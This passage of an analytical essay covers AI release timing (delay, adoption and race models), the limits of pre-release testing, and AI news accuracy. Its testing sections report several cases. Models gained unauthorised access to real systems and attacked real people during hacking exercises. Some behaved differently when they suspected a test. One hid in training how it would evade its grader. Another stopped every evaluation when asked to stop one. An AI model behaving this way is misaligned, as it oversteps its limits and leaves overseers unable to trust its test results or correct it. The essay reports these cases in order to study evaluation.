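| Release now | 15 | −12 |
| Wait, and tests reveal the truth | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 6 | −21 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on whether the company can reverse the harm and whether anyone learns anything without a release. Anyone who wants a delay therefore has to argue both that the harm would last and that the extra time would produce evidence. Waiting without learning is worse than immediate release even when the harm is reversible, and it is the worst of the four choices when the harm is irreversible.

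Information can also be valuable without being worth the wait. When the harm is reversible, the tests raise the value of waiting from 6 to 9, but the company still does better by releasing now and getting 15. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value, which is the value of learning to somebody who has already chosen to wait, from the net value of waiting, which a decision-maker needs to know.

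Waiting can be worthwhile even if the tests are imperfect. If they detect a harmful system with probability s and never flag a harmless one, waiting is worth 9 − 30 × (1 − s) when the harm is 300. This is positive only if the tests detect more than 70% of harmful systems. Experiments are needed to find out whether real tests do that well.

### Why Acemoglu and Lensman favour gradual adoption

The example treats release as a single decision, but a society can adopt a technology in some sectors and not in others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. If so, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become,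 and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, may be unable to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

A sector should switch when

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not return to the old technology. The loss includes all the future output of the old technology and the damage done by the new one, minus what the new one still produces.

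Adoption should be gradual because μ falls with each year that passes without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent and assume that a disaster, if there is one, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without one, μ is about 8 percent, and after 40 years about 3 percent. As μ falls, switching becomes worthwhile in one sector after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If every sector switched at the start, a disaster would trap many more of them.

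In the paper's illustration, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, the interest rate is 4 percent, and half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60.

A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, it does more damage when people misuse it, and that damage keeps growing. At an interest rate of 4 percent, losses that grow by 2.6 percent a year have a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss. If they grow by 3.8 percent a year, the present value is 500 times the first year's loss. Second, the benefits also extend further into the future, so a delay of a few years removes a smaller share of the total.

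Faster growth slows adoption only after a certain date. With the numbers above, the first sector in the model switches after about 18 years under slow growth and about nine under fast growth, though the last sector switches later under fast growth. Faster growth also speeds up adoption if the damage in a sector is smaller than the output the new technology brings. The model requires the technology to grow more slowly than the interest rate, because otherwise the sums become infinite. This excludes the explosive growth some AI companies expect.

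The figures of 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for AI either. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so at first nobody gains by switching. Many programmers would say that AI has been worth switching to for some time. Changing the model's numbers would change the length of the wait, but the argument for gradual adoption would still hold.

Private firms will adopt AI too fast if they bear only part of the damage, because they make the same calculation as society but with a smaller loss. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, because the sectors where a disaster would hurt the public most are not always those where it would hurt firms. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy and still be profitable for the platforms that carry it.

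A government could correct this by taxing each sector's use of the technology by the amount of expected damage its firms ignore, but it would need to know a great deal about every sector. A single tax rate would be simpler and would slow adoption in every sector, but it could not correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors are free to decide when to adopt the technology and the government bars the others from using it until a set date. They compare this with the European Union's stricter rules for high-risk uses.

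### Gans on learning through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls their assumption "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can learn only by using AI.

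His model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b, but if AI is harmful, using it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner, who represents society, initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If AI is harmful, the chance of a warning in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so there is no warning without adoption.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible. With no chance of learning, the planner should adopt AI only if μ is below b/d. When use reveals the truth, the limit rises to

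(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period. (The January 2024 version prints a minus sign in the denominator, but a plus follows from its own payoffs.) Let b be 10 and d be 30, and count both periods equally. The limit then rises from one third to one half. A planner who thinks AI is 45 percent likely to be harmful expects to lose 3.5 in the first period. But that planner will continue only if AI proves harmless, which is worth 5.5 in the second. Adopting AI is worth 2 overall, and refusing it is worth nothing.

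If adoption is irreversible, the planner cannot escape the damage after the warning. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 30 percent would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn from using it. Since there is something to learn, the planner should start with about 58 percent of the economy and go further only if no warning appears. A planner who puts the chance at 36 percent would not adopt AI at all without the chance to learn, but with it should try AI in about 44 percent of the economy.

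Gans summarises how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption, compared with a world where nobody learns. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI in that world.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Learning without use | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

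*Economic Policy*, the journal that published the article, went further in a summary titled *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. The summary describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head" when people can learn about AI's harms only through real-world use, leaving no reason to delay. That is true only if adoption is reversible. When it isn't, the optimist in Gans's own model slows adoption, much as Acemoglu and Lensman would advise.

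### What separates the two papers

The models differ mainly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that information arrives with time, while Gans assumes that it comes from using the technology. They also treat reversibility differently. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector some chance of being unable to switch back, while Gans analyzes fully reversible and fully irreversible adoption separately. This second difference causes little disagreement. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero in Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

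The disagreement is therefore fairly narrow and concerns people who think AI is probably not worth its risks and could learn more only by trying it. Gans would have some of them try it, while Acemoglu and Lensman would have them wait. On either view, people who are already optimistic and face reversible harms should adopt AI.

Neither assumption fits every harm. Biologists can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen without releasing the model. Testing a chatbot before release shows little about how it will change schooling, because teachers and pupils will change their behaviour in response. In Gans's own schooling example, AI may at first discourage students by making their work harder to assess, and later help them by tutoring them individually. A laboratory study might find the early harm but miss the later benefit.

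Gans's assumption also exaggerates how much use is needed to discover harm. In his model, adoption in 1 percent of the economy gives a 1 percent chance of a warning. But if a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial with 5,000 people would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one victim, though researchers would still have to recognise the cause. A small trial fails mainly when the harm appears only at scale. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments and calls the choice between AI and no AI a false dilemma. He also wants governments to find ways to make adoption more reversible, which would help under either theory of learning.

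Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in one model, which allows, for instance, for side effects that appear only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately, or how far its interests differ from the public's. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how far the company can scale up in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence arrives. A company that learns something alarming can still go slower than the cap.

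Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. The point about learning supports Gans. The point about harm is weaker, since a risk can be too high even if nothing goes wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it.

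### Competition between developers

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms ignore part of the damage, but they don't race one another. In a race, a company that waits may achieve nothing except losing the market to a rival.

If two companies have the same system and the irreversible harm is again 300, a harmful release by either one costs both of them 300. If the rival waits, a company gets 9 by waiting and −12 by releasing, so it should wait. If the rival releases now, the company gets −21 by waiting and −12 by releasing, so it should release, even though both companies would be better off if both waited.

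Leaders of AI companies have described much the same position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. When asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies keep advancing a technology whose development might destroy them both, even if no one uses it. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than when another small advance would raise profits, in percentage terms, by less than the added risk of disaster. If news of a stop travels slowly, or if each company strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both may race until disaster comes. Better monitoring usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can do harm at first,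 because each company is tempted to keep going and watch for the other to stop first.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic, concluding that even a disaster that frightened everyone would not slow the race. He assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that the rival is already racing. The catastrophe then counts equally against racing and holding back, so it does not affect a company's choice. Likewise, in the example, when the rival releases now, a company gains 9 by releasing too, whether the harm is 300 or 300,000.

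That conclusion depends on both of his assumptions. So far no company has won everything, and leads have been short. A company can also influence its rivals by stopping, if they can see and believe that it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's model therefore seems closer to the present situation, and it gives a practical reason for putting outside evaluators inside the companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once there are more than a critical number of companies, they race towards artificial general intelligence even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

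### Harms without an upper limit

Waiting for tests is worthwhile in the two-period example because the harm, though large, is finite. If the harm has size H, waiting is worthwhile only when the tests miss at most 90/H of harmful systems. That limit is 30 percent for a harm of 300, 3 percent for 3,000, and nine in 100,000 for a million. If the harm has no limit, no imperfect test is good enough, and the example becomes an argument for never releasing anything that has any chance of being harmful.

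Acemoglu and Lensman avoid this problem by setting damages at between one and five times a sector's output. That may be reasonable for disinformation or unemployment, but it leaves out extinction. The economist Charles Jones includes extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) and finds that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people value becoming richer. A common assumption is that every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. Large enough gains from AI could then justify a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If each doubling instead adds less than the last, and total wellbeing has a ceiling, the acceptable risk is far smaller, because no amount of wealth can make up for a large risk of death.

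Few people would accept the one-in-three gamble, which is a reason to distrust the assumption behind it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts instead from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. This approach treats the harm as finite but still supports very costly precautions. But it counts only people now alive, and someone who also counts future generations would accept less risk.

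### Systems that change with each release

Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans all treat AI as one technology that is either harmful or not, so people only need to learn which once. But AI companies keep replacing their models, and one model's good behaviour is only partial evidence about the next.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the value of waiting by separating two dangers. One arises in each month that a model is running, and the other arises with each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless safety researchers use the time to make later models safer. The value of waiting depends on how much protection a month of their work provides.

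Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay. In his main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and the regulator allows 12 more. Without protection, the last model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers have to halve the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to the work. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan's central estimate.

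One option is to do safety research first and then develop the models at the original pace. Gan finds that a version of this plan, in which safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI over five years. Even 8 percent is a terrible risk, and a ceiling of 1 percent a month would still allow a cumulative risk of 26 percent over 30 months.

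These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety, or how much of what researchers learn from one model still protects people from the next. Until someone does, a regulator who announced a ceiling and a deadline would be guessing that both could be met.

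## What testing before release can and cannot find

In the two-period example, waiting for tests was worthwhile only if they would detect more than 70 percent of harmful systems. Real tests have no single detection rate, because the chance of finding a fault depends on how often it appears. Testers will almost certainly find a fault that appears in one conversation in a hundred, but will probably miss one that appears in one conversation in a million. Both would occur every day on a service the size of ChatGPT.

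### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its conversations, and testers hold n conversations like the ones its users will have. The chance that they see no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in n test conversations drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Testers who see no failure can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, but they can't rule out a lower rate. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the model may still fail about 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, a billion conversations a day would produce about 300,000 failures.

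The true number could also be zero, since 3/n is only an upper limit. But a fault that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, and it would occur about 1,000 times a day in use. Testers would need about 1.2 million conversations for a 70 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and about three million for a 95 percent chance.

A large developer can probably afford to run three million automated conversations, but making them realistic and checking the answers is harder. If the program that grades the answers detects only half of the failures, testers need twice as many conversations to catch the same number. Red-teamers choose requests that are likely to go wrong, so they find faults that random sampling would miss, but their results don't show how often ordinary users will encounter those faults. The acceptable number of failures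 depends on the harm they could cause, since a single workable plan for a biological weapon could be a disaster even though a thousand wrong cooking times a day hardly matter.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Engineers who design a dam to survive a once-in-a-thousand-years flood may have only a century of river records, so they study how the largest recorded floods are distributed and extend the pattern to rarer ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, applied the same branch of statistics, extreme-value theory, to language models.

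A model does not always answer the same request the same way. In an ordinary test, each request is made once and the answer is recorded as harmful or not. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability of a harmful answer, which can be above zero even for a request the model nearly always refuses. They then looked only at the requests with the highest probabilities, because much of the risk comes from them.

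Write Q(n) for the probability of a harmful answer to the most dangerous request that one would expect to find among n requests. Jones and colleagues assumed that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = c / nᵏ

and estimated the constants c and k from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. To take an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 requests gets a harmful answer one time in 1,000,000, and the worst of 1,000 requests gets one one time in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. According to the formula, it will fall by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

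| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A model that refused every request in the test could therefore have a serious weakness that somebody would find after release.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these requests as the test and larger ones as a stand-in for deployment. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations they tried, including tests of only 100 requests, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor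 of about fifty, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. This improvement is important because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. They also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment in which they sampled whole answers. In that experiment, 75 percent of the forecasts were right about whether the most dangerous request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

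A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten can still be useful, because it distinguishes a fault that will occur a thousand times a day from one that will occur once a year. But the method assumes that people will make the same kinds of requests after release as in the test, only more of them. Attackers rephrase refused requests and copy tricks that worked for others, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such changes.

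They also forecast only up to a thousand times the size of their tests. A billion conversations is 100,000 times as many as 10,000 tests, and although they expect the pattern to continue that far, nobody has checked. Testers also have to decide which behaviour to look for. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, passed its tests because none of them specifically measured flattery.

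### How much the situation matters

Anthropic has searched its own records for one kind of rare failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the exercises to the real internet.

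Anthropic found three of these cases in about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. In July 2026 the UK's AISI ran a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on. The model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

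The failure rate is about one in 120 million in Anthropic's widest search, one in 47,000 in its first search and one in five in AISI's exercise. The three figures involve different models and standards of seriousness, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the wide range suggests that a failure rate depends on the situation at least as much as on the model. A tester who picked 10,000 of the widest search's 481 million transcripts at random would almost certainly have found no failures. The one-in-five rate is a poor guide to ordinary use of Claude, because AISI had turned off the public version's safeguards.

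AISI's exercise took place after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, raised the company's estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". The company said the incidents had made it less certain, so its earlier tests had evidently left it too confident.

### Models that suspect a test

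UK AISI distinguishes between testing what a model can do and testing whether it will misbehave when it has the chance, and considers the second much harder. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer has shown that it can, but a model that behaves well may do so only because it recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced pollution while it lasted.

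In one of AISI's tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it might be under evaluation, 凤凰网 reported in December 2026. Test results are still useful if a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, but they become less useful the more that suspicion changes its behaviour.

Anthropic had investigators examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity during an automated audit, and a judge then scored each transcript. In 43 percent of them, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 percent. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. This is a fair complaint, because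 43 percent would be harmless if suspicion changed only the tone of an answer, but a much smaller percentage would be alarming if it made the model hide a dangerous habit.

Even experts with full access to the records can disagree about why a model behaved well in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the hacking exercise, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree over whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. In other AISI tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

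Suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt AISI's exercise as a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people through the software they used. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to have thought that nothing was real. A model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it in real use, as Mythos 5 did.

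More realistic tests would help. Anthropic reran a week of real requests from its own programmers before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, according to *claude mythos preview*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the report a developer publishes on a new model). But developers may not know when a test is realistic enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its analysis, that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

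### Looking inside the model

If researchers could read a model's intentions directly, it would matter much less whether the model recognised a test. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, aims at something like this. For years Anthropic's interpretability team tried to understand models completely by breaking them down into meaningful parts and working out how the parts interact, but a complete account has proved difficult to obtain. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change by December 2025, as Smith and seven co-authors explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

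The less ambitious methods are making progress. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Such tools can reveal what a model does not write down. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, reports that during one training episode, Mythos Preview considered how to disguise its actions from the program grading it but left this out of its written reasoning.

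Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A translation can be wrong, and there is usually no independent record of the model's "thinking" to check it against. Using an alarming translation as a reason to investigate is therefore safer than accepting an innocent one as proof of good intentions.

Researchers also need interpretability tools more than they used to. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. Interpretability may therefore have to improve considerably just to make up for what testers can no longer learn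 from a model's written reasoning.

### Effects that need millions of users

Suppose a job applicant uses a chatbot to write a better covering letter and gets an interview. If every applicant does the same, all the letters become good and employers can no longer use them to tell applicants apart. A tester who studied one applicant at a time would find only the benefit. More careful testing of this kind would not reveal the harm, because it doesn't exist until most applicants use chatbots.

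Widespread use of one model can also lead many people to make the same mistake. If 1,000 accountants each have a 1 percent chance of misreading a new tax rule, about ten will get it wrong and their colleagues can correct them. If all 1,000 rely on one model that has a 1 percent chance of misreading the rule, the average number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 1 percent chance that every accountant is wrong at once and none can correct the others. Testers might catch the misreading if they thought to ask about that rule, but testing the model would not show them how many accountants had stopped checking its work.

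Researchers mostly study such effects after release. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that examines how people use Claude on a large scale and interviews them about it, with nearly 81,000 people taking part in one study. Surveys of this size can find effects that people notice in their own lives, but an applicant whose letter no longer counts may never learn why. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a guide to research on AI safety, puts monitoring the wider AI ecosystem under societal resilience, separate from checking whether a system works as specified. This division is sensible because monitoring the ecosystem requires data on schools, employers and markets that no AI developer has.

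### What tests caught in 2026

Tests before release have nevertheless changed what companies released. Anthropic knew how well its Mythos models could hack before criminals could use them, so it restricted the first model and, as its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains, added safeguards to the public version of the next.

Biological tests have had similar results. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It therefore gave the public version the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

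To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants difficult scientific tasks, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These are opinions, and a comparison with people working without the model would be stronger evidence. The graders also gave no submission more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and found that the model often exaggerated how original its ideas were.

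Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 remains below the company's higher biological threshold, but he is not convinced that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His doubt is reasonable, because testers can infer from a series of small improvements that the next model will be somewhat better, but not when somebody will find a way around the remaining weaknesses. The limitations listed in Anthropic's Risk Report also include sudden changes as models grow.

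Developers have caught bad behaviour as well as dangerous abilities. When someone asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation, it stopped every evaluation on the system, even though it had been warned to be careful. IST notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions and that Anthropic considered the final model "greatly improved", though not entirely free of reckless or deceptive behaviour.

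Formal tests did not find all of these problems. Before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours running about a dozen kinds of checks. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card's alignment chapter, reports that this review missed the most concerning behaviour. Anthropic observed such behaviour in "testing and early internal use", according to the passage reprinted in *claude mythos preview system card*. Staff therefore helped to protect the public by using a model that was not yet fully understood, but this exposed them and the company's systems to the risk first.

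### Trials with real users

A limited trial extends this kind of learning to people outside the company. If 50,000 volunteers each have ten conversations a day for 30 days, they will have 15 million conversations in total. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 15 times, whereas 10,000 laboratory tests would probably miss it. The volunteers also bring real problems, which the model is less likely to treat as tests. Jones and colleagues could use these requests to make better forecasts.

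The developer still has to notice the 15 failures among 15 million conversations. To do so, it needs volunteers who report problems, monitors that look for the right things, and permission to read at least some of the conversations. A month is also too short to show whether people gradually lose a skill, and a trial that relies on volunteers is unlikely to include thieves.

A well-designed trial can reveal some collective effects too. A company could give a model to every pupil in some randomly chosen schools and to none in others, then compare the classes over a year. Unlike a trial with scattered individuals, this would show what happens when a whole class has the model and teachers change their lessons in response. But it could not show what happens to universities or employers once every school-leaver has grown up with such a model.

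### Where more testing would help most

People who call AI "not understood" may mean its internal workings, its behaviour in use or its effects on society. Tests before release are most useful for predicting behaviour, especially for finding dangerous abilities. Careful testers may well detect a model's ability to help with a weapon at the 70 percent rate that made waiting worthwhile in the example, though nobody has measured how often they succeed. They have much less reason to be confident about how a model will act when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

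Progress in understanding how an AI system works internally depends mainly on interpretability research, which so far gives testers useful clues but no full explanation. Testers can learn almost nothing about the system's effects on society from laboratory tests. To study those effects, a company would have to run long trials and arrange for independent researchers to start measuring them before the general release.

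## What AI has done to the supply of information

No AI company published a trial of this kind before people began asking chatbots about the news. Critics often cite this use as an example of a release that came too early. *The Great AI Release*, an essay from the United Nations University, accuses companies of running "one of the largest uncontrolled social experiments in human history", eroding trust in digital media and undermining democracy. The essay offers no measurements, but other researchers now have some.

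### How many people get news from AI

About one person in ten uses a chatbot for news in a given week, according to an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories reported in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The share was 7 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent call chatbots their main source of news. Use is 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest.

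*One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a higher figure. Ofcom, the British media regulator, interviewed 5,397 adults and found that 21 percent had used AI for news in the past month, rising to 37 percent among those aged 25 to 34. The figure is probably higher partly because the survey asked about a month rather than a week. Many more adults, 77 percent, had got news from the BBC.

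Many more people use AI to get information than to get news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), which covers nine countries, six of them with figures from earlier years. In the week before the survey, 38 percent of respondents had used AI to get information, up from 11 percent in 2024, and 9 percent had used it for news. Fifty-seven percent had seen an AI-written answer in a search engine, whether or not they wanted one. Someone who searches for why petrol prices have risen and reads the AI summary may not realise that they are getting news from AI.

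The critics are right that people have quickly come to use AI this way, though most still use it alongside other sources. They seem to use it more for convenience than because they trust it. According to Simon, 64 percent said they used AI because it was faster and easier, and only 21 percent because it was more reliable than other sources. But 72 percent of those who used it for news trusted the answers, which matters a good deal if the answers are often wrong.

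### What journalists found in 2,709 answers

The best-known evidence on accuracy is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. They took the questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and did not choose them to cause errors. Each broadcaster also asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible.

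Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They judged whether the answer was accurate, was properly sourced, separated fact from opinion, added opinions of its own, and gave enough context. On each point they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

The journalists found at least one significant fault in 45 percent of answers, and a fault of some kind in 81 percent.

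| Assistant | Any significant fault | Significant sourcing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45 percent covers several kinds of fault, though people sometimes quote it as the share of answers that were false. The most common fault was bad sourcing, as when Gemini credited a claim to a broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20 percent of answers, with the four products almost level at 18 to 22 percent. In one inaccurate answer, Copilot told a Dutch tester both that Francis was the current Pope and that he had died in April. In 12 percent of the answers that included direct quotations, the quotations were significantly wrong, and some were apparently invented.

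The assistants did worst on questions that people need news to answer. Excluding sourcing faults, 47 percent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant fault, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Yet the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes the extra questions some broadcasters added.

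Broadcasters compete with chatbots for an audience, so they have an interest in chatbots doing badly. Blind grading and a second round of checks reduce this problem, but the share of answers judged faulty ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another, and some journalists were probably stricter than others. A more serious limitation is that nobody graded what people would otherwise have read. In Britain, 39 percent of adults get news from Facebook, so people who ask a chatbot may otherwise have relied on a stranger's post.

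The assistants were improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant fault fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent about six months later. The comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of some products, which should have reduced faults, but also included more questions about developing stories, which should have increased them.

The EBU has apparently not repeated the study since. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an event in Geneva that July, still relied on the 2025 figures. Those figures come from models such as GPT-4o, which are now far behind the frontier, and today's assistants very likely make fewer plain factual errors. They may still mislead in other ways. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes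 chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Regular measurement would help. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, runs a benchmark, and its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports on it.

### Summaries in search results

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, reach more people than any other AI answers and are among the hardest to judge. The EBU and BBC left them out because Google often showed none for their questions. The Reuters Institute notes that Google switches the summaries off for some news searches, especially on breaking stories, and shows them for background questions. This is a small example of restricted release, and it is sensible because it withholds the summaries from the questions that chatbots answered worst.

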